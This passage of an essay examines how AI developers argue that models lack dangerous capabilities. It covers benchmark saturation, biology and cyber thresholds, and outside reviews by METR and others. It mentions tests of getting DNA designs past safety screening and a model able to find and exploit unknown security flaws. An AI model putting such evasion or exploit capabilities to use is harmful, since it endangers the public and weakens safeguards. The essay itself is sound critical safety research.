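A claim's scope has to fit the model tested. A paper that tested only GPT-5.4 mini could make claims about models in ordinary deployment, but not about the frontier.

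Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks a core item. They estimate that reporting the core items would take about two sentences. For Model M, those sentences might be: "We tested M-2, the version of 3 November 2026, with its reasoning mode on. Our conclusions concern M-2 and not current models in general."

The checklist is still a proposal, and its two published versions differ. The paper lists the model version, scope and reasoning mode as core items, while a separate specification calls for rejecting papers that omit the version or the testing date. The date should also be a core item for claims about capability limits, because evidence from a failure weakens as new models appear.

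A bigger omission is that none of the 13 items covers how researchers chose their benchmarks. A paper about Model M could satisfy nearly all of them while citing only the puzzles and the deliveries. The item on matching conclusions to evidence comes closest, but a reviewer can't apply it to results that the paper leaves out. A fourteenth item could cover disclosure of the benchmark pool and the selection rule. Disclosure lets readers recognise a poor set-up, although it doesn't improve one.

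### When "cannot" means "safe"

A developer who wrongly says that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon may release it without the safeguards it needs, which is more serious than the embarrassment a critic may face for wrongly saying that a model can't plan. Restricting a harmless model also does harm, but usually much less.

How sure a developer must be that a model lacks a dangerous capacity depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe is 50 times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one, the developer should drop the restrictions only when the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. This is a much stricter standard than showing that the model probably lacks the capacity.

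Developers usually use an inability argument to justify confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They show that, even with the best elicitation available, the model fails a proxy task that any model capable of the harm could do.

Failing a proxy test supports the claim that a model lacks a capacity only if the test is easy enough that a model with the capacity would pass it. Most benchmarks don't meet this condition, because a capable model can fail them for irrelevant reasons. The model also has to be trying to pass. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes scored poorly on biology tests because it refused to answer, so for several of those tests Anthropic used an earlier version without the usual safety training.

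Some proxy tests can rule out a danger but can't establish one. Anthropic describes one of its biology tests, on designing RNA sequences, as "necessary but insufficient". A model that could design new biological agents should do well on it, but a model that does well may still be unable to design them. Once models pass the test, evaluators can no longer use it to argue that those models lack the ability.

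### Tests that no longer rule anything out

That has now happened to most of Anthropic's automated biology tests. Before testing, the company sets a "benchmark of notable capability" for each one. Mythos 5.1 did as follows:

| Test | Anthropic's benchmark | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.22 | 0.58 |
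| Getting DNA designs past safety screening | All 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| Designing RNA and predicting its function | 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | An existing protein model | Exceeded |

The first three tests concern known weapons. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training, so it applies safeguards. The last two tests concern CB-2, a higher threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but it calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for that decision.

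Tests of AI research ability have also saturated. Recent models beat the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI stopped arguing that its Astra model lacked critical cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", based on internal tests and expert assessments. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold for such capabilities. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, so evaluators can't use that test to rule out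 capabilities in Astra or a stronger model.

Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. Models in the higher tier can carry out whole operations on their own and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic said it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" but that the model was getting closer, and added safeguards anyway. The two companies define their thresholds differently, so their classifications don't show that one model is more dangerous than the other.

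A developer that can no longer rule out a danger can act as though the danger were real. Ho and Berg describe an early example in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks they were meant for, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

Developers can also argue that a model lacks a capacity by comparing it with a stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This saves a lot of testing, but if the verdict on the stronger model was wrong, the error carries over to the weaker one.

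### Does the case then rest on whatever models still fail?

Developers who kept replacing solved tests with unsolved ones would make the same mistake as a critic who cites only unsolved tests, though with the opposite motive. Anthropic hasn't done quite that in biology, where the CB-2 verdict relies on what human testers saw. The only test Mythos 5.1 clearly failed was DNA screening, and Anthropic plans to drop it because the test's automatic grading may reject workable designs and accept unworkable ones.

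Those testers found four weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced new ideas.
- It went along with users' plans when it should have challenged them.
- It sometimes misreported what earlier studies had found.
- It gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses.

Better prompts and harnesses helped somewhat, but Anthropic says that the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted.

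This is better evidence than a low score on an odd benchmark, because the testers watched people try to use the model for something close to the dangerous task. But Anthropic had named only the first two weaknesses when it assessed the previous model. The new tests revealed the other two, which Anthropic then judged disqualifying. Almost any model will have some shortcoming that looks disqualifying afterwards, so evaluators would be more convincing if they listed in advance the weaknesses that would keep a model below the threshold.

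Some of the human evidence also points the other way. In one exercise, biologists worked with the model to protect a crop against a fictional engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A user can supply some of what the model lacks, so the two together may be able to do what the model can't do alone. Only five biologists took part, and their task was defensive, so the exercise doesn't show that the model can replace the world's leading experts.

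*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a short outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's verdict but considers the evidence for it thin. The verdict may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemical weapons. One of the three rated it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, while the other two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. With ratings that far apart, three other experts could have given a different impression.

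The review also suggests that elicitation was weak on the RNA test. People had two to three hours, worth roughly $300 to $750 at the wages it quotes, while the model had a million tokens, costing about $50. The review recommends giving the model a larger budget or showing how its score changes with the budget. It criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check its conclusion about biology.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Most of the automated tests were saturated, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest probability employees could give for Opus 4.6 replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%". Employees who put the probability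 at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer, so the survey could not show whether the risk was below 2%, the level a developer needed to get below in the earlier example.

Five employees at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported such automation.

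METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model did particularly well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but was below expert level in open-ended research and in judging arguments. The case for a limit here does rely on the tests that the model still fails, but METR had a separate reason to give them weight. It expects real AI research to depend more on judgement than most tests do, with feedback that is sparser and takes more resources to obtain. Anthropic also uses a test of problems its engineers have solved, and says that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%. Stating that figure makes it much easier to see when the claim has failed.

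A model that can't replace researchers can still speed them up a great deal. METR had made this point in its review of the Opus 4.6 argument, and Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers both replacing researchers and speeding them up. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited this estimate in disputing Anthropic's decision that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. The failed tests of judgement may have been sound, but they addressed only whether the model could replace researchers.

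### Moving thresholds and sudden jumps

Developers also define the capacity being tested, and they can change the definition. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists revised thresholds for AI research and new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They might therefore have met the old one.

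The new wording may describe the danger better. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path. Either way, a reader who compares verdicts from before and after August 2026 is comparing answers to different questions. Developers could avoid this confusion by reporting the verdict under both wordings whenever they change a threshold.

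In November, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but doubted that tests of this kind would reveal a sudden jump in capability early enough. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the weaknesses that currently hold the models back, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

The results that Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's system card show the difficulty. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, almost 80% more than the 8.4 days estimated for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The verdict stayed the same despite the higher estimate. It may well have been correct, but Mowshowitz asks what number would have changed it.

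Capabilities sometimes jump suddenly. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos scored 80% on GraphWalks, a benchmark with very long inputs, where earlier models had scored below 40%. Anthropic describes the arrival of Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that moved its whole trend line upward. A model can also become more useful after release without being changed. ARC-AGI-3 scores, for example, rose when testers switched harnesses. Tests run before release won't measure improvements that users discover months later.

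Anthropic has some protection against recognizing too late that a model has reached the CB-2 threshold. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than weaker models, even though it judged that neither had reached CB-2, so the safeguards would already be in place if that judgment turned out to be wrong. This is sensible because a late verdict could do more harm than an early one, and it makes the exact moment of crossing the threshold less important.

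*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making such steps routine. With a single final threshold, any missing ability counts as a reason to say "not crossed", however much else the model can do. Under the proposal, developers would commit to intermediate levels before testing, and a partial result would trigger stronger precautions unless the developer could justify doing without them. For example, Anthropic could decide now that the first plan to score above 5 out of 10 for feasibility will trigger tighter access controls and an outside review, even if testers still find that the model has few ideas of its own.
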